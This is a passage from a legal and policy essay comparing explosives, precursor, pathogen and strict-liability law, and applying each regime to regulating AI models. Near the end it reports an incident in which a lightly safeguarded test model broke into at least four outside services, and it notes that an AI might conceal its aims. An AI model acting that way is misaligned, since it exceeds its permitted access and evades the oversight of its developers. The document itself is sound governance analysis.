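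They sent the question back to ATF without ruling that APCP was harmless or that it was not an explosive. A district court cancelled the classification in March 2009, as ATF's *Open Letter to All Federal Explosives Licensees and Permittees* (2009) reported. The classification had lasted 38 years and had been in dispute for about ten of them. The 2025 list excludes APCP by name.

### Concentration limits for ordinary goods

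A purpose test does not cover products that people buy for harmless reasons but that a bomb-maker could use as ingredients, known as precursors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) bars members of the general public from acquiring, possessing or using certain precursors above stated concentrations by weight.

Some precursors have two limits. Suppose the lower limit for a substance is 10% and the upper limit is 30% (these figures are invented). Anyone may buy a 5% solution. A private buyer needs a licence for a 20% solution, and can get one only in a member state that issues them. No private buyer can get a licence for a 40% solution. The regulation ended licensing for four chlorates and perchlorates because lawmakers saw no legitimate use for the public above the lower limit. According to a European Parliament summary, authorities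 add up the chlorates and perchlorates in a mixture, which presumably stops sellers from staying under the limit by combining several of them.

EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) explains in its recitals that the lower limit is a concentration at which the product still works for its ordinary purposes but is significantly less likely to end up in an illegal explosive. Lawmakers did not have to show that everything below that limit was safe. The upper limit depends on a further judgement that the public has little legitimate need for stronger products, because weaker ones or alternatives can achieve the same effect. A ban would be much harder to justify where there was no adequate substitute.

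Numerical limits like these are easy to enforce because an inspector can measure a concentration without asking about the owner's plans. But they don't cover combinations of lawful things. An American appeals court, the Fifth Circuit (1977), noted that a person may legally own every component of a petrol bomb and still commit an offence by assembling them.

### Possession and the "lawful object" defence

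British courts can convict people for making or possessing explosives before an attack, even if prosecutors cannot prove what they were planning. Parliament rushed through the Explosive Substances Act 1883 because of fears of Irish nationalist terrorism. Section 4(1) makes it a crime, now punishable by up to life imprisonment, to make or knowingly possess an explosive substance in suspicious circumstances. The definition of "explosive substance" is very wide and includes materials for making explosives and equipment that someone intends to use in an explosion.

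The prosecution must first prove circumstances that create a reasonable suspicion that the defendant did not have the substance for a "lawful object", meaning a lawful purpose. The defendant can then escape conviction by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that there was such a purpose, and merely denying a criminal plan is not enough.

Courts have accepted that self-defence can be a lawful purpose for possessing explosives, even when the defendant has broken licensing rules. In a Northern Irish case from 1971, a Catholic man living in a Protestant area had received threats and acquired a pistol and ammunition, which counted as explosive substances. The appeal court held that his purpose could be lawful even though he had no firearm certificate. English judges later said the same about a man who broke licensing rules by making petrol bombs to protect his property from rioters.

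In *R v Copeland* (2020), the UK Supreme Court extended this reasoning to curiosity. Chez Copeland, a 22-year-old with autism spectrum disorder, had become interested in explosives after watching a film about bomb disposal. Police found that he had made no more than about ten grams of HMTD, a sensitive high explosive with no commercial use, in a garden shed. He said that he wanted to understand explosives and planned small detonations in the garden, as he had done before with other substances. The trial judge had ruled that experimentation and self-education could not be a defence, and the Court of Appeal had agreed.

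The Supreme Court reversed this by three votes to two. Lord Sales, for the majority, wrote that experimentation and self-education are purposes in the ordinary sense of the word and are not unlawful in themselves. He pointed out that Victorian explosives law had allowed people to make small quantities for chemical experiments. The defence could still fail at trial if the defendant knew that his experiments would injure others or was reckless about the risk. Lords Lloyd-Jones and Hamblen would have required him to explain how he would use the explosive and why that use would be lawful. They considered "private education" an inadequate explanation, especially for detonations behind a terraced house.

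The dissenters had the stronger argument about danger to the neighbours, but the majority's reading fits the statute more closely. The majority's ruling only allowed Copeland to put his defence to a jury. Later in 2020, two men convicted before the ruling asked to appeal out of time. In its judgment, *Flint & Anor, R v*, the Court of Appeal commented on how difficult the defence may be to establish in such cases.

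One Canadian possession offence requires proof of intent, so suspicion is not enough. Under section 81 of Justice Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a person faces up to 14 years in prison for making or possessing an explosive substance with intent to endanger life or seriously damage property, or to enable someone else to do so. According to the record on openparliament.ca, Allan Rock told the House of Commons in 1997 that the Canadian definition of an explosive substance also includes anything a person intends to use to make one. An ordinary product can therefore meet the definition if its owner plans to use it that way.

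### Applying these methods to AI models

Physical testing has the clearest counterpart for AI. A developer can give a model programs with known flaws and count how many it manages to exploit, much as a laboratory subjects a powder to shock and heat. The UN scheme also suggests a way to treat safeguards, which are comparable to an explosive's packaging. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so an authority could test the model without safeguards and then test each product as customers receive it. A change to the filters would require a new test, and a developer whose product failed could improve the filters and resubmit it. This approach is weakest for open-weight models, because every user can remove the safeguards. It also assumes that a test reliably shows what the tested item can do, which is more doubtful for a model than for a powder.

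A list of models would be easy to consult but would go out of date quickly. ATF has published the same list three years running, whereas Mythos went from an early version to Mythos 5 in about two months. A general definition behind the list would cover new models, as it does for unlisted explosives, but somebody would have to apply it to each one. The APCP case suggests that if an American agency listed a model because it was "much better" at hacking than ordinary software, a court applying the same standard would ask how much better, at which tasks, and compared with what.

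The EU's concentration limits resemble a capability threshold combined with restricted access. Fable, which passes cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, is a little like the diluted product that anyone can buy, and Mythos is like the strong one sold only to approved buyers. But the EU could justify its upper limit partly because the public can manage with weaker products. It's less clear that people can manage with weaker models when looking for software flaws. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need the strongest model available, since a weaker one could miss a flaw that an attacker's model finds.

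A possession offence modelled on the 1883 Act could apply to someone who keeps an "uncensored" model together with stolen passwords and notes on a hospital's network. The suspicion would rest mainly on the notes and passwords, because many people download open models for ordinary reasons. After Copeland, a hobbyist who wanted to learn how such models behave would have a plausible defence.

The purpose test is the worst fit for a general-purpose model. People use such models mainly for things like writing, programming and answering questions, so attacking computers is neither their primary nor their common purpose. A rule worded like the American one would not cover them, just as it does not cover petrol, however good they became at hacking. Discovering a dangerous ability that the developer never intended, such as the skill with virus shells that Anthropic reported, would not change this.

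The rule would cover a small model that a security company built solely to break into its clients' systems with their permission. The company's good intentions would not exempt it, just as the quarry owner's do not, because the test concerns how the product works. The specialised model would therefore need a licence while a far more capable general one would not, roughly the reverse of what a regulator worried about hazard would want. A legislator could broaden the test from "primary or common purpose" to "any foreseeable use", but that would probably cover every capable model and much ordinary software.

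Congress left petrol out of the licensing scheme and used a wider definition for crimes. A similar approach to AI would let developers release general-purpose models without a licence and impose heavier sentences on people who use them in attacks. It would spare ordinary users much paperwork but would not keep a dangerous model away from anyone before the first attack.

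## Pathogens: classification by expert criteria and by what an experiment could produce

Regulators cannot test a pathogen the way they test an explosive, because the harm it could do depends on how it would spread through a population and whether doctors could treat it. US officials therefore rely on expert judgement. They use it in the Federal Select Agent Program to list specific organisms and toxins and control who may hold them. Under separate policies on federally funded research, they also use it to assess what an experiment could produce, which may not be on any list.

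### How an organism gets onto the list

Congress started the select agent programme in 1996 to control the transport of organisms and toxins that terrorists could use, according to the National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations*. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 also restricted possession and use. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that threaten animals, plants or their products. The departments share responsibility for agents that threaten both people and animals, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins*.

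Section 262a, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the HHS Secretary to list every agent and toxin that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. The Secretary must consider how exposure affects human health, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, and whether effective drugs and vaccines exist. The Secretary may add any other criterion, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups, and must consult outside scientists. USDA's criteria, in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of certain biological agents and toxins*, include effects on the marketability of farm products.

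Unlike anything in explosives law, the criterion about drugs and vaccines concerns the state of medicine as well as the organism. A good new vaccine could weaken the case for listing a virus even if the virus had not changed. The test therefore mixes hazard and risk. It also has no weights or minimum score, so a laboratory cannot work out from the statute alone whether an organism belongs on the list and has to look up its name.

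Some listed agents are in a stricter category called Tier 1. Occupational Health & Safety (2011) reported that a panel of federal experts, which President Obama created in 2010, scored all 82 agents and toxins then on the list against 20 criteria. The ability to cause mass casualties was one ground for choosing an agent. Researchers who work with Tier 1 agents face additional screening and monitoring.

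The regulations also have exceptions. A researcher may hold a small amount of a listed toxin without registering, and the limit differs by toxin. HHS and USDA can exclude a weakened strain of a listed organism if an applicant shows that it poses no severe threat. If somebody later restores the strain's ability to cause disease, the controls apply again.

### What follows from listing

A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register and show a lawful purpose. It may give access only to people who need to handle the agent, and it must send their names to the government at least every five years. The Attorney General checks the names against criminal, immigration and national security databases. HHS can inspect the laboratory and keeps a national database of who holds which agents and where. The public cannot obtain these records through freedom of information requests.

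Laboratories must promptly report thefts, losses and releases outside the containment area. Breaking the rules can bring a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for an individual or $500,000 for an organisation. Criminal penalties go up to ten years in prison, according to the National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010).

Congress also made exceptions for medicine. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed organism in a patient's sample does not have to register if it reports the finding and then transfers or destroys the sample as the regulations require. Licensed medical products that contain a listed agent are normally exempt. In a public health emergency, the Secretary can exempt a person for 30 days and extend the exemption once.

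People who are refused access can ask the Secretary for a review and then go to court. Both the Secretary and the judge may consider security evidence that the applicant never sees. An AI company could similarly have to challenge a designation without seeing the secret test results behind it.

### A review that removed five agents

HHS and USDA must review their lists at least every two years, but one review took nearly five. USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) asked for comments on possible removals in March 2020 and published a proposal in January 2024 (APHIS, 2024). The public had until 1 April to respond. Both departments published final rules on 17 December 2024, and the changes took effect a month later.

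The rules removed five pathogens from the list: three species of *Brucella* (bacteria that infect livestock and can also infect people), African horse sickness virus and a crop pathogen. APHIS (2024) said that removing regulatory barriers would help research on vaccines and diagnostic tests. According to a print version of its announcement, the controls had kept the public safe but limited the amount and types of research on countermeasures.

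APHIS argued that the label on *Brucella* was hindering work that could reduce the danger, not that the bacteria had become harmless. Removing the label did not take a lawsuit, and the reason was better than in the rocket-fuel case, where ATF lost in court because it had explained its classification badly.

The same review made some controls stricter. HHS and USDA moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List*. They loosened another control by doubling the amount of certain conotoxins that a researcher can hold without registering, from 100 to 200 milligrams. After the comment period, HHS dropped its proposal to remove the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1. It also declined to add hantaviruses, according to the outline of the rule in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select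 Agents and Toxins*.

Some attempts to remove agents fail or take several rounds. An earlier USDA proposal, described in Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*, would have removed two *Brucella* species and a weakened strain of anthrax. The *Brucella* species stayed on the list until 2025, and the anthrax strain was not among the five agents removed. Still, this removal process works better than any other in the rules on dangerous things discussed so far. The agencies must reconsider the list regularly, publish their reasons and respond to comments, and they sometimes change their minds.

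### Why a list of names is not enough

The list identifies organisms by scientific name, so it is poorly suited to new or altered organisms. One species can include both dangerous and harmless members. A new organism is outside the regulations until scientists have named and studied it and officials have added it to the list. The National Research Council committee considered this backward-looking approach appropriate for the programme's purpose, which is to keep known dangerous organisms away from people who might use them as weapons.

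The committee's main task was to decide whether officials could instead predict select agent status from a genetic sequence, the order of the chemical units in an organism's DNA or RNA. This mattered because laboratories were gaining the ability to make genetic material from a sequence, without a sample of the organism. The committee concluded that prediction was not feasible and would not be in the foreseeable future.

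One of the committee's two reasons was biological. Predicting what a single protein does is the easiest problem of this kind, predicting what a group of proteins does together is harder, and predicting what a whole organism does in a controlled environment is harder still. Whether a microbe will cause disease and spread depends on the microbe, its host and their surroundings, and the committee called predicting this a problem "of the greatest complexity". It thought that, for the foreseeable future, only experience with an agent could reliably show how hazardous it was.

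The other reason is that listing also depends on things like economic impact, intelligence about possible attackers and the availability of treatments, which biologists couldn't read from the sequence even if they solved this problem. The committee calls "Select Agent" "a policy designation" rather than a scientific description.

The committee did think that computers could *classify* sequences. Software can compare a new sequence with known families and determine whether it is close enough to a listed organism to count as that organism. This would give laboratories and DNA suppliers a clearer boundary, though it would not prove that a sequence classified as a listed organism was dangerous. The committee also suggested a "yellow flag" system for sequences that deserve a closer look. Because the flags would have no legal force, officials could update them much faster than the list.

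In 2010, the committee reasoned that people who could not predict what a genome would do could not design a new one either. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked. Anthropic's 2026 result on virus shells, mentioned earlier, also suggests that prediction is improving. The committee's confidence that new designs were out of reach is therefore no longer justified, but its conclusion probably still holds for legal purposes, because both results concern simpler problems than predicting how a new pathogen would behave in people with immune systems.

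### The 2024 policy and expected outcomes

Research policy on altered organisms classifies experiments by what they are likely to produce. The federal government adopted policies on "dual use research of concern" in 2012 and 2014, and one on potential pandemic pathogens in 2017. The 2017 policy had little effect. The HHS panel responsible for it reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

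The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the older policies and widened them. Category 1 still applied only to listed agents, which included all select agents and many other serious pathogens. An experiment on a listed agent fell into the category if scientists could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and if the results could be misused to pose a significant threat. Category 2 covered work that could reasonably be expected to produce an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, whatever organism the researchers started with.

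An outcome was "reasonably anticipated" if people with relevant expertise would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". They did not have to be confident that it would happen, but a highly unlikely outcome did not count, even if it was technically possible. The lead researcher made the first assessment, a committee at the institution checked it, and the funding agency verified the result.

Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", which roughly means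 experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order defined this research by seven outcomes and did not list organisms.

The change affected tuberculosis research. The 2024 policy had expressly left the tuberculosis bacterium off its Category 1 list, yet about half of the 40 projects that officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Critics quoted there object that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. A list can exempt an organism for such reasons, but an outcome test will still cover it unless reviewers consider the same facts.

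### The replacement policy of July 2026

The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but the White House approved the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

| Question | 2024 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
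| What does the label cover? | Research on listed agents, or research that could yield an enhanced pandemic pathogen | Research on any biological agent |
| By what test? | Reasonably anticipated outcomes, plus a significant threat | Seven outcomes, plus possible "significant negative societal consequences" |
| Who decides? | Researcher, institution and funding agency | The same, with an independent body for "potential" cases |
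| What follows? | Oversight and a plan to reduce the risk | A funding ban, or review and conditions for "potential" cases |
| How does it come off? | Officials can update the list of agents | Researchers can redesign the experiment to avoid the outcome |

The policy bans federal funding for research that seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, if serious consequences for society could follow. Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome goes to the independent body, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. The policy explains "potential" in the same words the 2024 policy used for "reasonably anticipated", but it does not define a substantial risk. A researcher who put the chance of a dangerous outcome at one in ten could not tell from the text whether the project was banned or needed review.

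ASPR, HHS's preparedness agency, nonetheless calls the result "a single, clear standard" in its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that many scientists disagree, including some who want tighter rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage infectious-disease research generally. The critics are right about the wording, though the review body could make the policy more predictable by publishing its criteria and enough detail about its decisions.

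In late 2026 much still depended on how agencies would carry out the policy. It set a deadline of 18 October for the review body and two different deadlines for the agencies' guidance, which work out as 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, kept the flagged projects paused until the guidance and the review body were in place. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described them as paused in September. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) on a wider biosafety policy proposes extending rules written for genetically modified material to all biohazards.

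Enforcement relies mainly on funding. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for federal life-sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that take no federal money are only encouraged to follow the policy, and according to the policy, stopping all such research would require new legislation. The select agent rules, which remain in force, do cover private laboratories. The policy's test therefore carries weaker sanctions than the select agent list, although only the test can deal with a new organism.

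### Comparison with AI capability thresholds

The select agent list is comparable to a list of named AI models, while the research policies are closer to a capability threshold. The 2026 policy covers an experiment that would make a microbe spread more easily, whichever microbe it involves. A capability threshold, such as those in AI companies' safety policies, likewise applies to any model that reaches it.

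In both cases, the person who wants to do the work also makes the first judgement about its danger. The 2026 policy allows the independent body to audit up to a quarter of researchers' statements that their work is *not* dangerous. An AI regulator could usefully copy this, because developers have an interest in finding that a new model falls just short of a threshold, and a regulator that examined only the models they reported would miss those cases.

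The select agent criteria are also useful for AI. Asking about available treatments is a little like asking how quickly software maintainers can repair the flaws a model finds. The reason for removing *Brucella* applies too, since a label that kept defenders from using a model could leave more flaws unrepaired. Under a rule like the one on weakened strains, a model whose developer has trained out a dangerous capability could be exempt until somebody trained it back in, though the regulator might never find out if the model's weights were open.

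The biggest difference between pathogens and AI models is physical custody. The National Research Council found that the select agent rules work best for known stocks, which pass from one registered laboratory to another with a record of each transfer. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Registration could still work for closed models that a few companies keep on their own machines, but it would do little about an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

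Timing is also different. Reviewers can consider the likely results of a proposed laboratory experiment before it starts. If the work unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the researcher must stop and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The developer of a general-purpose model may discover a dangerous ability only after training has finished, when it is too late to stop the training but still possible to withhold the model. A review lasting nearly five years would also be far too slow for models that improve within months.

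The threat of losing research grants would not have much effect on AI companies either, because they raise most of their money privately. A legislator who wanted to copy the outcome test would need another sanction, such as fines or a licensing requirement.

AI models that help design organisms fall between the two fields. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The policy applies once somebody proposes to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that a White House group will monitor developments in AI and biology. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening is a sensible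 control because a person with a dangerous design still has to obtain physical material, and a supplier can refuse to sell it. A person who uses an AI model to write code for a cyberattack needs no such supplier and can run the code as soon as it is written.

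## Motor vehicles and blasting: strict liability for dangerous things and activities

A blasting contractor can follow every rule and still crack a neighbour's wall. In American and English civil courts, people who suffer accidental harm normally have to prove negligence, a failure by the defendant to take reasonable care. Under that rule, the neighbour of a careful contractor would get nothing. Strict liability makes the contractor pay even if it took reasonable care. It is a milder response to danger than a licensing requirement or a ban because it does not itself restrict the blasting.

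### From a burst reservoir to six factors

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case that the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself. The judges held that a person who collects something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there at his own risk. The House of Lords limited this to "non-natural" uses of land, so from early on the rule applied only to unusual dangers.

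Most American states came to apply similar reasoning to explosives, but New York long resisted. From 1893, New Yorkers had to prove negligence unless the blast had physically invaded their property, for example by throwing rocks onto it. The state's highest court abandoned this rule in *Spano v. Perini* (1969), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability*. Contractors digging a tunnel for New York City had set off 194 sticks of dynamite in one day, 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage whose owner said the blast had wrecked it. Chief Judge Fuld wrote that nobody disputed the right to blast, and that the question was who should bear the cost of the damage. The court held blasters liable for the damage they cause, even without negligence, because blasting is risky however carefully people do it. The owner still had to prove that the blast had caused the damage, which the contractors' expert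 blamed on poor maintenance.

The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises such rulings in its Restatements, which are not binding but which judges often follow. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977), anyone who carries on an "abnormally dangerous activity" is liable for resulting harm to people, land or movable property, even if they took the utmost care. This strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. For example, if a blaster drops a crate of dynamite on somebody's foot and it doesn't explode, the blaster is not strictly liable for the injury.

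Section 520 has six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- (a) there is a high degree of risk of some harm;
- (b) the harm is likely to be great;
- (c) reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk;
- (d) the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- (e) the activity is inappropriate to the place;
- (f) its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Judge Richard Posner illustrated them with an 1822 case about a hot-air balloonist who accidentally landed in a New York vegetable garden. A crowd ran to rescue him and trampled the vegetables, and the grower won compensation. The balloonist had not been careless, since nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely. But ballooning was risky and rare, it had little value to the community, and he could have done it outside the city.

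The factors have no fixed weights, though a grave danger is not enough by itself. In *New Meadows Holding Co. v. Washington Water Power Co.*, a case about underground gas pipes, Pearson wrote in a concurrence that factors (a) and (b) alone could not justify strict liability. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) reduces the test to two parts. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be one of common usage.

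Driving might well satisfy the first part of the newer test, since even a careful driver can kill a child who runs into the road, but it is excluded as a matter of common usage because nearly everybody does it. Posner reasoned that people probably don't regard such a familiar activity as very hazardous and have probably found ways to make it safer. Drivers also impose much of the danger on one another, whereas the garage owner in Brooklyn posed no such danger to the blasters.

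### A leaking tank car near Chicago

Posner's discussion of the balloonist comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979 a tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a rail yard near Chicago. The authorities evacuated the neighbourhood for a few hours and ordered the railway company to clean up the spill, which cost nearly $1 million. The company sued the manufacturer, which had leased and loaded the car, and argued that shipping the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous.

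The trial judge agreed and the appeal court did not, although both used the six factors. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) compares their reasoning. The trial judge gave most weight to the location, since about 3,000 residents had to leave their homes. He judged common usage by how many people take part in an activity, and very few ship acrylonitrile by the tank car. Posner, writing for the appeal court, gave most weight to reasonable care. He reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode valves, so carelessness had caused the leak, and the threat of a negligence suit was enough to deter carelessness. He also thought it unrealistic to send the chemical around the cities, because the main rail junctions are in them.

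The railway had emphasised how toxic and flammable the chemical was. Posner replied that abnormal danger is a property "not of substances, but of activities". Natural gas is poisonous and flammable, but running a gas well is not abnormally dangerous. A manufacturer is not engaged in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product foreseeably becomes dangerous in other people's hands. The railway's lawyer had conceded that her argument would extend to the 52 materials ranked as more hazardous than this chemical on a list of common rail cargoes. The Illinois Courts' notes to the state's model jury instructions cite a similar ruling about the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals.

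This approach is almost the opposite of the federal explosives list, which covers dynamite no matter who has it. A judge who followed Posner would have to ask what the defendant did with an AI model, such as train it, test it, publish its weights or run it as an agent, and not just whether the model was dangerous. Sykes thinks the outcome of the case was sensible but doubts that the six factors are a good guide to it. The two courts' disagreement supports that doubt, and lawyers would have even more room to disagree about AI.

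### Florida and German law on cars

Two other legal systems treat the ordinary car as dangerous without requiring proof that driving is unusual. In *Southern Cotton Oil v. Anderson* (1920), the Florida Supreme Court held that a car in operation is a "dangerous instrumentality". An owner who lets someone else drive must pay if the driver negligently injures a third person, even if the owner chose a sensible driver and maintained the car well. Florida courts later extended the doctrine to golf carts and farm tractors. The rule is strict only for the owner, because the victim still has to prove that the driver was negligent. Owners are generally not liable for what a thief does with the car.

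Under section 7 of the German Road Traffic Act, if the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures a person or damages property, its keeper (*Halter*) must pay compensation even if nobody was negligent. The keeper is roughly the person who controls the vehicle and bears its running costs, often the owner. The main defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have prevented. If someone takes the car without permission, that person is liable instead, unless the keeper was at fault for making this possible, for instance by leaving the key in an unlocked car.

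German law also requires keepers to have liability insurance so that there is money to pay victims, who can claim directly from the insurer. In return, the Act caps what a keeper owes without fault, generally at €5 million per accident for deaths and injuries. The cap doubles if an automated driving function causes the accident.

| Question | US abnormally dangerous activities | Florida | Germany |
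|---|---|---|---|
| What does the label cover? | An activity, such as blasting | Cars and some other vehicles in use | Motor vehicles in operation |
| By what test? | Six factors, or significant risk plus uncommon usage | Whether this type of vehicle is dangerous in use | Statutory definition of a vehicle |
| Who decides? | Mostly state judges | State judges | Parliament |
| What follows? | Whoever carries on the activity pays without fault | The owner pays for a permitted driver's negligence | The keeper pays without fault, backed by insurance |
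| How does it come off? | The activity becomes common or care makes it safe | Judges or the legislature change the rule | Parliament amends the Act |

The German criminal courts' view that a car is not generally dangerous by nature is consistent with section 7. The courts are deciding whether a killer deserves a life sentence, whereas section 7 governs who pays for an accident. Lawmakers can reasonably accept a much broader label when the result is an insurance claim.

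### The case for strict liability for AI

Keith Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI, like dynamite, creates a risk that care cannot fully remove. "Ultrahazardous" is the older word for "abnormally dangerous". Porcaro relies largely on what AI companies say about their own products. Developers report that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computer systems, and they admit that safeguards will always be imperfect. Porcaro's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and it broke into at least four outside services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Under Porcaro's proposal, a victim could recover the full loss from either the company that hosts a model or the person who uses it, and no jury would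 have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes so quickly.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil is concerned with what negligence law leaves out. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether the driver needed such a large car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether a developer carried out the usual tests but probably not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. If the usual precautions are inadequate, as Weil thinks they are, a developer could take all of them and leave the victims to bear the loss.

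Under strict liability, a company still has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it. Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. Suppose that insurers can cover at most $10 billion for one event (an invented figure), and that there are 1,000 of these smaller accidents for every catastrophe. Courts could then make developers pay in advance for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten smaller accidents, the limit would be $100 billion. The proposal therefore depends on AI systems causing small accidents before large ones, and Weil acknowledges that a system able to conceal its aims might not.

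According to an event notice from Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework by then also included compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. German vehicle keepers must also insure, but Weil rejects the kind of liability cap they have. Weil thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to make developers fear a catastrophe.

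### Benefits, common usage and criminals

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, gives the most detailed reply and defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability. One of its objections to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models do but receive only part of the benefit. For example, a chatbot's answers about medicine doses might be worth $100 to the public, cause $20 of harm and earn the developer $10. Under strict liability the developer would lose money, so it would make the chatbot refuse such questions, even though the answers do more good than harm. Under negligence the chatbot could keep answering, as long as doing so was reasonable.

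Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would address this by subsidizing beneficial activities. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not help, because the developer would still save money by blocking each risky answer. Only a subsidy for particular answers would change that, and no legislature is likely to create one. This argument is convincing for everyday medical questions, but less so for a release that could help somebody shut down a city's power supply, because the benefits the developer isn't paid for would have to be enormous to justify it.

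Ramakrishnan also expects the common-usage rule to become harder to overcome as more developers build models with dangerous capabilities. That is a sound reading of the *Restatement (Third)*, but it's an odd result for safety policy, since building such models would stop being classed as abnormally dangerous because more developers were doing it.

Another objection concerns people who misuse a model. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for that. American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous goods strictly liable for what buyers do with them, and the commentary to section 20 attributes the danger of guns to their improper use rather than their sale.

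Weil thinks guns differ from AI because nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, whereas AI developers can build safeguards against misuse. This distinction causes problems for Weil's own argument. If the safeguards work, reasonable care is enough and factor (c) is not met. If users can remove them, as they can with open weights, the model is rather like a gun.

The law on harm caused by third parties is less settled than the gun cases suggest. Section 522 of the older Restatement keeps strict liability when a third person causes the harm carelessly or even recklessly, but it takes no position on intentional acts, as vLex's *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016) notes. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves had blown up an explosives store near Anchorage to hide a theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies that ran the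 store liable, partly because earlier break-ins had made another crime foreseeable. Its opinion, available from Justia, also describes how the first Restatement treated explosives as uncommon because comparatively few people handle them. An AI company that failed to stop repeated attempts to steal its model weights would be in a similar position to the explosives companies, while one that deliberately published its weights would be closer to the gun seller.

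Some advocates would limit strict liability to harm from "abnormally dangerous capabilities". Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw the line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify, but it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code would, or one that finds them only in simple code. These capabilities differ in degree, and judges would have to weigh risks and benefits much as they already do in negligence cases. This difficulty is a better argument against letting judges draw the line than against having one. The EU's concentration limits for bomb ingredients also divide a continuous scale, and lawmakers published them before anyone had to comply.

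Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove instead. If a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from that alone. This would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside a company, and their difficulty is one of the main reasons people give for strict liability. Ramakrishnan does not expect lawsuits to be enough, because fear of them may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Ramakrishnan therefore also wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

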